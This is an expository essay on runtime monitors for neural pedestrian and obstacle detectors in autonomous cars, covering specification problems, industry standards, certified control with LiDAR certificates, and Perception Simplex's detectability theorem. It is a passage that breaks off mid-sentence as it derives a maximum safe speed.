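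In that form, the condition does not test whether the detector's output is correct. A detector that reports an empty road for every image satisfies it. If the detector misses a pedestrian in x, the condition requires it to miss her in every nearly identical image too.

The global version, which requires the same answer for any two images that are close together, has the opposite problem, because no useful detector can satisfy it. A long series of tiny changes can turn a picture of an empty road into a picture of a pedestrian. If the answer never changed between neighbouring images, it would be the same for both pictures. Engineers would have to exempt the boundary between images with a pedestrian and images without one, but they could not write down that boundary in the first place.

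### "If a human can see it"

The best-developed attempt combines robustness with human judgement. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) requires that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect the network's either. The changes can be large and realistic, such as frost, blur or a big increase in brightness.

They first defined a scale for how much an image has changed, running from 0, for changes that are invisible or improve the image, to 1. For visible damage, the score is one minus a standard measure of how much visual information survives. They then showed each image to online participants for a fifth of a second and asked whether it contained a car. About 2,000 people took part, and five judged each image. The threshold for each kind of change is the point at which human performance drops by a statistically significant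 amount.

People's accuracy did not drop for frost up to 0.84 on this scale, so the first requirement is that a network be at least as accurate on images frosted up to that level as on the clean ones. The second requirement concerns how often the answer stays the same after the change. Its threshold for frost is 0.91, and it can be checked without labels for the test images.

None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some came close, such as ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, which scored 99.53% on clean images and 99.08% on images with added noise. That gap is smaller than the uncertainty of the estimate. Others failed clearly, including a model trained on small, low-resolution images that lost 8 percentage points when the contrast changed.

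This specification is machine-checkable, and checking networks against it revealed weaknesses that existing benchmarks had missed. But it is relative, because it compares a network's performance on altered images with its performance on the originals. Hu and colleagues illustrate the first requirement with a network that recognises one of three pictures of cars and two of six brightened versions. The network passes because its accuracy is one third on both sets.

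The requirement also applies to averages over many pairs of images. A car driving on a frosty morning has only the frosted image, with no clean original to compare it with, so the method belongs in testing before release. The thresholds don't carry over between kinds of image. For example, the limit for frost was 0.84 on one data set and 0.61 on another. The experiments covered only whether a picture contains a car, not where the car is. Hu and colleagues intend the definitions to cover object detection too, but left those experiments to future work.

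A requirement based on human perception also does not require the detector to find pedestrians whom people cannot see, such as someone in dark clothes on an unlit road, even though the car could still hit them.

### The training set and the list of conditions

In practice, developers specify a detector with data. Rueß and Burton write in *Safe AI* (2022) that, in supervised learning, a set of example inputs and outputs serves as the specification of the intended function.

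Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set is an inadequate specification. A specification is valuable for safety because it can cover infinitely many cases, whereas a training set covers only the cases it contains. Nothing guarantees that those cases are representative, and dangerous situations tend to be rare in the data because they are rare on the road. Training also can't count as verification, because it fits the network to the examples, and good performance on them is therefore not independent evidence that the network is right elsewhere.

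Developers could try to collect examples systematically. Rueß and Burton consider dividing the operating conditions by n yes-or-no features, such as rain, darkness or a wet road, which gives 2ⁿ combinations. Twenty features already give about a million, and forty give about a trillion. Even with one labelled image for each combination, nobody would know whether the detector was right on the next image with the same features. (Some monitors do use reference images as a specification, but to decide when to raise an alarm and not to define the correct output.)

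Seshia and colleagues describe the standard form of a program specification as P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y), meaning that if the input x satisfies P, then the output y must satisfy Q. The operational design domain lists operating conditions, for example daylight, dry roads and speeds below 50 km/h. These conditions supply P but not Q, the requirement on the detector's output.

The list is also hard to complete. Rueß and Burton describe a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that resulted from a rare combination of a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Each of these is ordinary by itself, and a list that allowed daytime driving would probably have allowed all of them.

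### Why developers train a network in the first place

These failures have a common cause. According to *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021), engineers use machine learning for perception because "no succinct, explicit articulation" of the expected relation between input and output is available. If someone could write that rule, a programmer could implement it without collecting labelled images. It would therefore be odd to expect a specification to turn up after the network is built. Seshia and colleagues similarly call it "very hard, if not impossible" to specify a task that mimics human perception.

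The argument is persuasive, but it depends on the task. Seshia and colleagues also discuss networks that sort lists, and for these a complete specification exists, as it did for Sha's sorting program. So a task can have a specification even when a neural network performs it.

No one has proved that a rule for pedestrians cannot exist. In a sense, every trained detector is such a rule, written in millions of weights. But people can't check that the rule is right by inspecting the weights, so it is of little use as a specification. Decades of effort have produced no short rule, and a monitor's designer should not count on having one.

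### A monitor that could judge every image

A monitor that could tell, without a written rule, whether any output was correct for any image would already be a perfect detector. If it rejected the answer "no pedestrian" for an image, the image would contain a pedestrian. Finding a full list of boxes would take longer, because one would have to propose many lists until the monitor accepted one, but the search would need no knowledge beyond what was already in the monitor. The engineers would then have to show that the monitor was correct, which is as hard as showing that the original detector was correct.

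*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes "specification networks", trained networks that stand in for properties nobody can write down. A rule could then require a driving network to slow down whenever a reference network recognises a pedestrian. The paper suggests that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV might supply these networks. Manufacturers would then have a shared reference to test against, which may well be useful. But the reference network is also a learned detector without a written specification, so if it misses a pedestrian, the driving network can miss the same pedestrian and still comply.

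Jackson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they considered a monitor with its own simplified perception. They wanted the monitor to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent collisions across a wide range of normal conditions. Either of the last two requirements is easy to meet alone, since a monitor can always intervene or never intervene. They argue that meeting both requires sophisticated perception, and that engineers cannot verify a monitor that has it.

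### How far the regress holds

The regress rules out a simple monitor that judges correctness in general, but an imperfect second detector can still be useful. Suppose the main detector misses one pedestrian in 100 and a cruder one misses five in 100. If their errors are unrelated, both miss the same pedestrian only once in 2,000 cases. Adding the cruder detector therefore reduces misses by a factor of 20, though the car now brakes whenever either detector reports an object that isn't there.

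The weak point is the assumption that the two detectors' errors are unrelated. Both detectors have difficulty with a person in dark clothing at night. If the second misses half of the pedestrians that the first one misses, the combined miss rate is one in 200, which is only half the first detector's rate. Jackson and colleagues warn that a second implementation adds less confidence than people often assume.

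Engineers can also check partial specifications, which rule out some wrong outputs without determining the right one. Salay and Czarnecki recommend writing the strongest partial specification available and checking it during operation, so that a violation can trigger an intervention. Besides the height limit, they suggest requiring that a pedestrian be within a certain distance of the road and not in a shop window, where the figure may be a mannequin. Once the monitor has a position and a map of the surroundings, checking these conditions is much easier than detecting the pedestrian.

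But these conditions only constrain pedestrians that the detector has reported. They can expose a ghost or an absurd size, but they all hold if the detector reports nobody. To catch a missed pedestrian, the monitor needs a condition that states when the detector must report someone. The sufficient condition with legs and a torso does this, and it is the one that requires perception.

Even when the detector reports a pedestrian, a necessary condition can be too weak to catch an error. The earlier box covered only two thirds of a pedestrian 20 metres away. If the person is 1.7 metres tall and the monitor gets the true distance from LiDAR, it calculates a height of 1.1 metres. That height is plausible for a child, so the output passes. Without LiDAR the check is circular, because software that inferred a distance of 30 metres by assuming a height of 1.7 metres will calculate the same height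 from that distance.

Some conditions do apply to missed objects. A pedestrian who was in the last five images should not vanish from the sixth, and if LiDAR pulses bounce off something in the road, the detector should report something there. Salay and Czarnecki suggest a more general solution, replacing the task with an easier one. For obstacle avoidance, it may be enough to separate objects from empty space. They think this task may be completely specifiable, in which case a conventional program could do it alongside the network. As with the rover in the previous section, the drawback is that the car may have to stop for things that a better-informed driver would ignore.

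Finally, checking an answer can take less computation than finding it, as it did for the sorted list. This isn't true of a bare "no pedestrian", because the monitor must search the whole image again to check it. Checking that answer takes less computation only if it comes with evidence that a simple program can examine, which certified control requires the main system to supply.

### Errors that matter only at some speeds and distances

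A complete specification would also be stricter than safety requires. It would treat every wrong output as a violation, although many of them have no effect on the car.

Dreossi and colleagues studied when classifier errors matter by simulating a car with an emergency braking system as it approached a stationary car. The system uses radar to measure distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that, it relies on a neural network that detects cars in camera images. The team simulated starting speeds up to 40 mph and starting distances up to 60 metres, first with a perfect image classifier and then with one that was always wrong. The classifier's output made no difference where both versions stopped in time or both crashed. An error can cause a crash only at the remaining combinations of speed and distance, where just the perfect version stopped in time.

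The team then searched this region for pictures that a real network, AlexNet, got wrong. At 25 mph and 40 metres, AlexNet failed to recognise a dim picture of a car in the middle of the road, and the simulation ended in a crash. An error at 45 metres was harmless at 25 mph but caused a crash at 27 mph. When the team moved the car in the 27 mph picture to the side, AlexNet recognised it and the system stopped in time.

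Another network, Inception-v3, failed to recognise a car less than 5 metres away. The error had no effect, despite looking like the worst of all, because the system was using radar at that distance.

Average accuracy does not show these differences. In a second simulation, Dreossi and colleagues trained a network to recognise cows on the road, and it reached 95% accuracy on its validation images. They then varied the cow's position and rotation and the amount of red in the image, and found a cluster of failures. In most of the simulations they ran with the misclassified images, the car hit the cow. The 95% figure was correct for the validation set, but it did not show which kinds of images the network got wrong.

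The same thing happens with the pedestrian and the car, which is travelling at 50 km/h, needs 20.7 metres to stop and takes ten images a second. If she steps out 60 metres ahead, the detector can miss her in 28 images in a row and the car can still stop in time. If she steps out 22 metres ahead, missing her in the first image is enough to cause a low-speed collision. A test that counts errors per image would record 28 errors in the first case and one in the second.

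Salay and colleagues developed Classification Failure Mode Effects Analysis, summarised by Ferreira and colleagues, to sort errors by their consequences. The method assesses what the car would do after each possible confusion between classes and how severe the result would be. For example, the braking system stops for pedestrians but only slows slightly for moving vehicles. If the detector labels a pedestrian as a vehicle, the car may hit the pedestrian. If it labels a vehicle as a pedestrian, the car stops unnecessarily and may be hit from behind. If it labels a van as a lorry, the car does what it would have done with the correct label, so the error can be ignored for safety purposes.

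This gives engineers a better target than accuracy, since they can concentrate test images and monitoring on the dangerous errors. Ferreira and colleagues note that monitor designers had not yet taken up the idea. It still doesn't give a monitor the missing rule, because determining whether a miss is dangerous at a given moment requires the true distance to the pedestrian. Rueß and Burton propose working backwards from the controller to the set of perception outputs that would keep the car safe, which is also the idea behind perception contracts.

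### What the car industry's standards ask for

The main safety standard for electronics in cars, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions. Engineers start from hazards, derive safety requirements for each component, and verify each stage of the design against the one before. Salay and Czarnecki point out that this process assumes complete requirements. A neural pedestrian detector has neither a complete specification nor an implementation that people can read and understand. Salay and Czarnecki calculated the share of recommended methods that remain usable when one of these is missing, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. With a readable implementation but no specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remained. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, 97% of the testing methods remained but only 26% of the verification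 methods.

The proposed amendment replaces the complete specification with two documents. The first is the strongest partial specification engineers can write. The second requires the training and test data to cover the range of inputs and include more examples where the risk is higher.

A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned, such as when a detector works exactly as built and still misses a pedestrian. As Rueß and Burton describe it from a draft, the standard divides driving situations into known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe. Developers have to reduce the known unsafe ones, look for as many unknown unsafe ones as a given level of effort allows, and then show that the remaining risk is acceptable. This is a sensible replacement for a rule that nobody can write, but it concerns the risk over many drives, so a monitor can't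 use it to check whether the output for the current image is right.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, specifically covers AI in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements for the AI component, attention to the quality and completeness of its data, and an evidence-backed argument that the component is safe enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) adds that compliance means re-examining components that developers had classed as irrelevant to safety, because AI in them can contribute to hazards even without a malfunction.

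Manufacturers already work this way. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes how BMW developed and won approval for its first Level 3 system, which drives itself in limited conditions while a human stays ready to take over. The framework lists insufficient specifications as a source of risk, alongside hardware faults, software faults and performance limits, and the developers had to reduce the total risk to an acceptable level.

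A safety argument for a car has to connect the car's safety to the performance of its detector. *The Missing Link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2022) offers a template that formally links the safety claim for the vehicle to the requirements on perception. The argument's conclusion is only as good as the evidence that the detector meets those requirements, which comes from tests on labelled data.

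## Certified control, a monitor that checks evidence instead of perceiving

Under certified control, the main system, which may contain any neural network, must supply evidence that the road ahead is clear. The monitor only checks that evidence and does not look for pedestrians itself. Jackson, DeCastro and colleagues described the idea in a 2019 workshop paper. The fullest account is the 2021 paper by Jackson and colleagues at MIT and the Toyota Research Institute.

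### Verifiable, tolerant and sensitive

Jackson and colleagues say a monitor should be verifiable (engineers can prove its code correct), tolerant (it causes few false alarms) and sensitive (it misses few failures across a wide range of ordinary conditions). They doubt that a monitor with its own simplified perception can be all three.

The argument for proof is that testing takes too long. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles, and a change to the code would invalidate the result. But proof takes a lot of work, so the part that needs it has to be small. The operating-system kernel seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and proving it correct took about 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years.

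Existing systems each fail to meet at least one requirement. Radar-based emergency braking may act too late to prevent a collision, so it isn't sensitive. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can be tolerant and sensitive, but it depends on the car's full perception system, which engineers probably cannot verify.

Falling snow shows why simplified perception does not solve the problem. Some of a LiDAR scanner's laser pulses bounce off snowflakes just ahead of the car. A monitor could filter out these readings, but someone would have to verify the filter. Without a filter, the monitor needs a limit on how many close readings it accepts. If it intervenes only when at least 10% of all readings are close, it misses a motorcycle that accounts for 6% of all readings.

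Jackson and colleagues contrast this with a 90% threshold, which they expect to stop the car in snow on an empty road. Read literally, that threshold would make the monitor react to snow less often, because it would wait until 90% of the readings were close. The example makes sense if 90% is the share of readings that must be clear. The car then stops when more than 10% are close, which heavy snow can cause, but it still hits the motorcycle. A single threshold can therefore be both too strict and too lax, and moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

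This makes the conflict plausible but doesn't prove it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes Perception Simplex as based on the opposite view, that a simple LiDAR detector can be adequate if it checks only whether an obstacle exists.

### Finding and checking

Certified control relies on a solution being easier to check than to find, as Sha's sorting example did. The main system finds an action and submits a certificate with it. The certificate contains the proposed action, some sensor readings and, where needed, an interpretation of them, such as the position of the lane lines. The monitor checks whether the readings support the action. If they don't, a simpler controller stops the car, according to the MIT CSAIL page *An Interlock for Self Driving Cars*.

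Some answers are almost as hard to check as to find. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a program that decides whether two graphs (networks of points and connections) have the same structure. If the program answers "no", checking the answer seems to require trying every way of matching the points. A camera-based report of "no pedestrian" is similarly hard to check if it comes without supporting evidence.

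LiDAR avoids this problem. A pulse that bounced back from a wall 40 metres away must have crossed the space in between, so the reading is direct evidence that nothing blocked that line. If many such lines lie close together, no large object can fit between them. The claim that the road is empty becomes a collection of small positive claims, each with its own reading. A camera pixel cannot support such a claim, because its colour does not show how far the light has travelled.

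A bug or an attack could make the main system submit false readings. In the full design, the sensor therefore signs each reading with a cryptographic code that the main system cannot forge, and adds the time so that nobody can reuse old readings. The main system can still choose which readings to submit. Richmond's (2020) MIT master's thesis, *"Certified Control" Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, compared several signature methods. Signing and checking 100 readings took 1.4 milliseconds with the fastest and 506 milliseconds with RSA, a common public-key method, while the scanner delivers a new scan about every 50 milliseconds. The team tested the signatures only in simulation, not on its model car.

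### The LiDAR certificate

To keep driving in snow, the main system first removes the snow from the scan. It treats a reading with few neighbours as a snowflake, since a solid surface usually returns many readings close together. It then selects the points for the certificate from the remaining readings.

The monitor works with an imaginary upright rectangle across the lane at the car's stopping distance, as wide as the lane and about as tall as a vehicle. Each point in the certificate lies on a straight line from the scanner, and the monitor calculates where that line crosses the rectangle. The points come in horizontal rows because the scanner has 16 lasers at fixed angles. The monitor then makes three checks:

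- Distance: every point is at least the stopping distance away.
- Spread: each row reaches from the left edge of the rectangle to the right edge, and the rows reach from top to bottom.
- Density: neighbouring points in a row are no further apart than a set limit, neighbouring rows are no further apart than another limit, and each point is close to the stated height of its row.

Suppose that the points in each row are at most 20 cm apart. An obstacle wider than 20 cm and taller than the vertical spacing must then block at least one line in the certificate, because it fully crosses at least one row and is too wide to fit between neighboring points in that row. But the pulse on that line came back from beyond the stopping distance, which would have been impossible with an obstacle in the way. So no such obstacle stands between the scanner and the rectangle.

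Richmond considers how a faulty or malicious main system might try to hide a mailbox, 1 metre tall and 25 cm wide, that is 10 metres ahead of a car that needs more than 10 metres to stop. If the certificate includes any reading from the mailbox, the distance check fails. Leaving out all the mailbox's readings creates a gap that fails the density check, and leaving out that whole side of the lane fails the spread check. If readings are signed, invented ones are also rejected.

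The same reasoning applies when a neural network misses a pedestrian. The main system then treats the road as clear, but it has no genuine readings from behind her to fill the gap. Simplex could not catch this error because its monitor received only the network's conclusion.

The smallest obstacle the monitor can catch depends on the spacing between readings. One of Richmond's settings rules out obstacles at least 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 metres, or 90 cm wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 mph. At 96 metres it would reveal a car but not a motorcycle. With the same angle between readings, the minimum width is about 20 cm at 20.7 metres, the stopping distance of the car in the city street, so an adult would be wide enough to catch if the rows were close enough together. A denser certificate lets the monitor catch narrower objects but takes longer to check. Richmond's certificates contained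 about 70 points from a scan of more than 25,000, and the monitor checked one in 0.6 milliseconds.

The geometry leaves part of the lane near the car unchecked. The lines spread out from the scanner, so halfway to the rectangle they cover only the middle half of the lane. A stationary object at the edge of the lane would have caused an earlier certificate to fail, when it was further away. But a pedestrian who steps off the kerb 10 metres ahead may be in the lane and still outside the lines. A designer could cover this area by adding rectangles at shorter distances.

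### Confetti, cables and 32 lines of code

Jackson and colleagues tested the monitor on a one-tenth-scale car. They dropped paper confetti in front of it to imitate snow. The main system removed the confetti from the certificate, and the remaining points were dense enough, so the monitor let the car continue. They then hung plastic cables to imitate fallen branches and altered the snow filter to remove the cables too. This left a gap in the points, so the monitor rejected the certificate.

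These tests show some tolerance and some sensitivity, but they don't give an error rate for either. The model car also couldn't measure its speed accurately, so the monitor always used the stopping distance for the car's top speed.

The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that filters the snow and builds the certificate. This ratio of almost 70 to 1 overstates the monitor's advantage, because 2,064 of those lines belong to general-purpose libraries and only 98 generate the certificate. However, this main system used no machine learning, and a real one would be far larger. The 32 lines matter more than the ratio, because they are the monitor code that engineers must verify. An earlier version described by Jackson and colleagues had 82 lines. The team later simplified the monitor by making the main system sort the points and supply the row heights. The tests on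 the model car used a version from before this change.

The team proved by hand that the short version performs the specified checks. For each loop, the proof gives a condition, for example that all rows examined so far have passed, and shows that it stays true after every iteration.

They also had to show that passing the checks means the road is clear. They used Z3, an automated theorem prover, to check that any stretch longer than the largest gap contains a point. Z3 found no counterexample for rows of 3 to 99 points. The limit of 99 matters little, because the written argument works for any number of points.

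But Z3 checked only this one-dimensional claim, and the step to two dimensions contains a small error. Jackson and colleagues add the allowed deviation from the row height to the spacing between rows once, but they should add it twice, because a point in the upper row can be too high while one in the lower row is too low. With rows 20 cm apart and an allowed deviation of 1 cm, the monitor is guaranteed to catch only obstacles taller than 22 cm, rather than 21 cm. The error is easy to correct, but it shows why it helps to have a machine check the whole argument.

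Proofs may also be getting easier to produce. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that build verified checkers for the output of logic solvers, with the same division between an untrusted finder and a trusted checker. In one test, a deliberately altered checker passed verification even though it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected, because the code that printed the result lay outside the proof. Easier proofs would make longer monitors practical, but a pedestrian detector would still have no specification.

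### What a valid certificate leaves open

The LiDAR certificate deals only with the size and shape of obstacles. A paper bag and a rock of the same size leave the same gap in the readings, so the monitor stops the car for either.

Other objects are dangerous but pass the check. The guarantee covers only obstacles that are both wide and tall enough, so a thin pole can fit between neighbouring points, and a slanted bar can cross every row without touching a point. A denser certificate would help with the pole, because the scanner takes thousands of readings in each row. It would help less with a horizontal parking barrier, which at a distance can lie entirely between two rows. Jackson and colleagues point out that these cases weaken the safety property but don't make it less credible. That is true, but an undetected barrier still endangers passengers.

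The design also adds a cause of false alarms. If a bug prevents the main system from producing a good certificate, the car brakes even if the road is empty. Jackson and colleagues think it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but admit it is more problematic when stopping is risky.

The sensors stay in the trusted base, together with the monitor and the brakes. A signature proves which device produced a reading, but not that the reading is correct. *MirrorGuard* (2026) studies mirrors that create phantom obstacles in genuine LiDAR scans. A mirror could also make a certificate falsely reassuring by deflecting the pulse so that the reading appears to come from behind the mirror. Richmond's signatures are not meant to protect against such physical tricks.

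### Certificates for lane lines

Lane lines are painted on the road, so a certificate for them needs a camera image. The main system submits the signed image, along with two curves that estimate the lane's edges. The monitor checks that the curves are parallel and the right distance apart, which is 12 feet (3.7 metres) on US freeways. It then filters the image for edges and bright areas, and checks that lane markings appear along the curves.

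Jackson and colleagues tried certified control on recorded drives with openpilot, a driver-assistance system that finds lanes with a neural network. The monitor caught several wrong lane lines, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. It also rejected a frame with faded paint. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, which is too slow for a production car.

Even a line that passes both checks may not be on the road. Some Teslas have swerved towards concrete barriers, apparently because sunlight on the barriers looked like a lane line. Another certificate therefore adds LiDAR readings along the two curves, so the monitor can check that the curves lie on the ground. On the model car, the monitor rejected a strip of tape that looked like a lane line in the camera image but was raised above the floor.

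In that test the monitor still had to use the main system's estimate of where the ground was without checking it. Richmond designed another certificate for the ground. The monitor could check it in about a millisecond, but generating it sometimes took more than 20 seconds, and the method assumed a flat road.

### Driving without explicit reasons

Jackson and colleagues say their most fundamental assumption is that a logical argument can justify the main system's design. End-to-end learning may not meet this assumption, because one network turns sensor readings directly into steering and braking and need not produce lane lines or a list of objects that could go into a certificate.

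Robotics researchers face a similar difficulty when they judge learned behaviour. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for judging it and finds that the fewer resources a verdict takes, and the earlier and more often it comes, the less it reveals about whether the robot did its task properly.

The assumption is less restrictive than it sounds for the LiDAR certificate. The certificate's evidence is about the road, not about how the network reached its decision, so a separate, equally untrusted program could select the readings while an end-to-end network drives. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) takes a related approach to a robot whose plans come from a foundation model. The model may propose anything, but the robot takes an irreversible action only when physical measurements confirm that the action's preconditions hold.

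The problem returns when safety depends on interpretation. For example, a set of distance readings cannot show whether a person at the kerb is about to step into the road.

### Successors on roads and railways

The MIT group went on to certify objects as well as empty space. Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, in *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, have the main system group LiDAR points into objects and give each object a velocity. The monitor applies five tests:

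1. The points of an object are close together.
2. They move at similar velocities.
3. The points of all objects together cover the scene without holes.
4. Points labelled as road are at ground level.
5. No object is within the stopping distance, given its own speed and the car's.

The last test lets the car follow a moving vehicle more closely than a stationary obstacle.

Guajardo and colleagues want the monitor to rely only on readings it receives, never on missing ones. An open road makes this difficult because a pulse that hits nothing gives no reading. They fill such areas with points at infinite distance. But a very dark surface may also return too little light to measure, and the monitor would then treat a missing reading as evidence of empty space.

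They tested the monitor in the Carla simulator. The scenarios included a bicycle crossing the road, based on the 2018 Uber crash that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The monitor correctly found that the bicycle was too close. However, in the frame they describe, the main system had already identified the bicycle as a separate object, so this did not test whether the monitor would catch a bicycle that the main system missed.

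Roßbach and Leuschel (2023) also applied the idea to railways in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, using neural networks to find three signs that control trains in a shunting yard. Their monitor cuts each reported sign out of the image and looks for two similar shapes at the angle required for that sign. On 28,283 artificially generated images, three versions of the network produced between 3,545 and 5,944 false detections each, and the monitor left at most three of them for each version. It also rejected some real signs, which reduced the smallest network's detection rate from 58% to 50%.

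This monitor does some perception of its own, but it can remain simple because railway signs, unlike pedestrians, have a standard shape that someone can write down. It examines only the signs that the network reports, so it cannot catch a sign that the network misses.

In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) connected the monitor to a simulated train that also had a safety shield. The shield used the known positions of the signals and stopped the train if the network found no signal where one was expected. With the shield alone, 82.8% of 500 runs were safe, but adding the monitor reduced this to 63.0%. The monitor removed every false detection, but it also rejected genuine signals, and the train could then run past a signal at stop.

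The car stops when its monitor rejects a certificate, whereas rejecting a stop signal removed a reason for the train to stop. Certified control therefore protects a vehicle only if the certificate has to justify moving. A monitor that requires evidence for obstacles or stop signals can make the vehicle less safe.

Certificates can also restrict what a system is able to do. Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Planning to Stop*, study robots that must pass through tight spaces and stop within 5 cm of a target. The best outside planner they tried found routes for 119 of 139 tasks, but only 13 of the tasks ended with a valid certificate. With their own planner, which searches for motions it can certify, 61 did. Its guarantee assumes that the robot's information about the world covers all occupied space. If that information comes from a neural network, a missed object breaks the assumption, so the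 network is again part of the trusted base.

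## Perception Simplex, a simpler detector that checks one property

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the monitor its own detector, whereas certified control keeps perception out of the monitor. The detector only has to determine whether something solid is in the car's path. Salay and Czarnecki had suggested that it might be possible to specify this task completely, and *Perception Simplex* tests the idea with a real algorithm.

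Lui Sha, who devised the original Simplex, co-authored the Perception Simplex paper, and the new design is similarly split into two layers. A mission layer drives the car, using whatever neural networks it needs. A safety layer of conventional software checks for obstacles that the mission layer has missed and brakes if it finds any.

### Four fatal crashes

The team chose this property after surveying fatal crashes of cars under automated control, four of which had public investigation reports. In three of the four, the system did not detect the object ahead: a truck in Williston, Florida, in 2016, a crash attenuator (a cushion in front of a barrier) in Mountain View, California, in 2018, and a white semi-trailer in 2019. In the fourth, the Tempe crash, the system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her.

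Four crashes are too few to show how common missed objects are. The survey leaves out 16 other cases because public reports weren't available, though Bansal and colleagues think these follow the same pattern. They also caution that their table describes how each system responded, not necessarily what caused the crash. Still, the Tempe case is a good argument for their design, because a monitor that ignores class cannot lose track of a pedestrian when her classification changes.

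### What the safety layer can ignore

Most of what a detector reports is unnecessary for avoiding a collision. Suppose the obstacles around the car occupy areas O₁, O₂ and so on. The car is clear of them all if its position is outside every one of these areas, which is the same as being outside their union. The safety layer therefore needs to know which ground is occupied, but not what occupies it or where one obstacle ends and the next begins.

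The detector also does not have to measure an object's exact height, only whether the car can pass underneath, as it can with an overhead road sign. Nor does it have to detect hidden objects. If a wall separates the car from oncoming traffic, avoiding the wall also means avoiding the vehicles behind it.

The last two requirements are that the distance to the obstacle is accurate within a bound and that the detection covers enough of the obstacle's width. The bound limits only overestimates of distance, because they can cause a crash, while underestimates make the car brake early. In their tests, the team allowed overestimates of up to 10 cm plus 5% of the distance, or 1.1 metres at 20 metres. For width, the detections must cover at least 75% of a line drawn across the near side of the obstacle, at right angles to the line of sight.

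Nesti and colleagues simplified perception similarly for their rover, whose monitor discards every LiDAR point above the rover's height of half a metre. Bansal's team went further and worked out which obstacles their detector is certain to find.

### How Depth Clustering finds obstacles

The safety layer uses an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering, which Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss, in *Efficient Online Segmentation for Sparse 3D Laser Scans*, describe in detail. It involves no training. A rotating LiDAR has a vertical stack of lasers, each at a fixed angle, and the algorithm compares the distances that neighbouring lasers measure in the same direction:

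1. It arranges the scan as an image with one row per laser and one column per direction. Each pixel holds a distance.
2. For each pair of neighbouring returns in a column, it calculates the slope of the straight line between them. On a flat road the slope is about 0°, and on the back of a lorry it is about 90°.
3. It assumes that the lowest return is on the road and works upwards. If the slope changes by more than a threshold from one pair to the next, the road has ended and an obstacle has begun.
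4. It groups the remaining points into separate objects.

To calculate the slope, let Rᵣ be the distance that laser r measures and ξᵣ the laser's angle below the horizontal. The vertical gap between neighbouring returns is |Rᵣ₋₁ sin ξᵣ₋₁ − Rᵣ sin ξᵣ|, and the horizontal gap is |Rᵣ₋₁ cos ξᵣ₋₁ − Rᵣ cos ξᵣ|. The slope αᵣ is the angle whose tangent is the vertical gap divided by the horizontal gap.

The original work used a threshold of 5°, while Bansal's team used 10°. A higher threshold allows for rougher roads, but at 10° the algorithm treats any object whose surface rises more gently than that as part of the road.

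### The detectability theorem

Because the algorithm uses only geometry, we can work out exactly which obstacles it detects. Bansal and colleagues call the result a detectability model. In the simplest case, the road is flat, the measurements are exact, and the obstacle is an upright surface of height h at distance D.

If the scanner sits at height S, the beam of laser r passes distance D at the height

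Hᵣ(D) = S − D tan ξᵣ.

Let r now be the lowest beam that hits the obstacle, so that beam r − 1 hits the road in front of it. According to Theorem 1, the algorithm detects the obstacle if and only if one of these conditions holds:

- h ≥ Hᵣ₊₁(D), which means that at least two beams hit the obstacle.
- Hᵣ(D) ≤ h < Hᵣ₊₁(D), so that only one beam hits it, and the slope from the last point on the road to the point on the obstacle exceeds the threshold. This slope is the angle whose tangent is Hᵣ(D) / (D − S/tan ξᵣ₋₁).

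The theorem first appeared in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022). (The text of *Perception Simplex* has ξᵣ₊₁ in the last formula, but its proof uses ξᵣ₋₁, which is correct.)

The proof for two beams uses three slopes: 0° on the road, αᵣ between the road and the obstacle, and 90° between the two points on the obstacle. The two changes in slope, αᵣ and 90° − αᵣ, add up to 90°, so at least one of them is 45° or more and exceeds any threshold below 45°.

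A scanner 2.184 metres above the ground, as in the Waymo data discussed below, can miss a low obstacle 20 metres ahead. If its beams are 0.32° apart, a beam at 6.40° below the horizontal hits the road at 19.5 metres, and the next two beams up pass the 20-metre mark at heights of 5 cm and 17 cm. Only the lower of these two hits a plank 10 cm high. The slope from the road to the plank is about 6°, which is below the 10° threshold, so the algorithm treats the plank as road. Both beams hit a box 20 cm high, and the algorithm detects it.

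Further results extend the theorem to leaning obstacles, sloping roads, small measurement errors and obstacles with a gap underneath, such as a car, whose body starts about 27 cm above the road. The minimum detectable height jumps up and down with distance because an obstacle falls between different beams at different distances. A straight line drawn above this jagged curve gives a rule of the form h ≥ aD + b. With the Waymo scanner, the actual minimum stayed below half a metre out to 75 metres.

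With Perception Simplex, engineers know in advance which obstacles the simpler detector can miss. The second, cruder detector in the earlier example had an error rate but no description of its errors. Knowing what can be missed, engineers can decide whether a 10 cm plank matters and, if it does, buy a scanner with more beams.

### From minimum height to maximum speed

The theorem also yields a speed limit. Suppose that a regulation requires cars to detect every obstacle above a certain height. The detectability model gives the distance within which the safety layer is certain to detect such an obstacle. The car must be able to stop within this distance, minus a safety margin. If D is what remains, L the delay before braking and a the deceleration, the highest safe speed is

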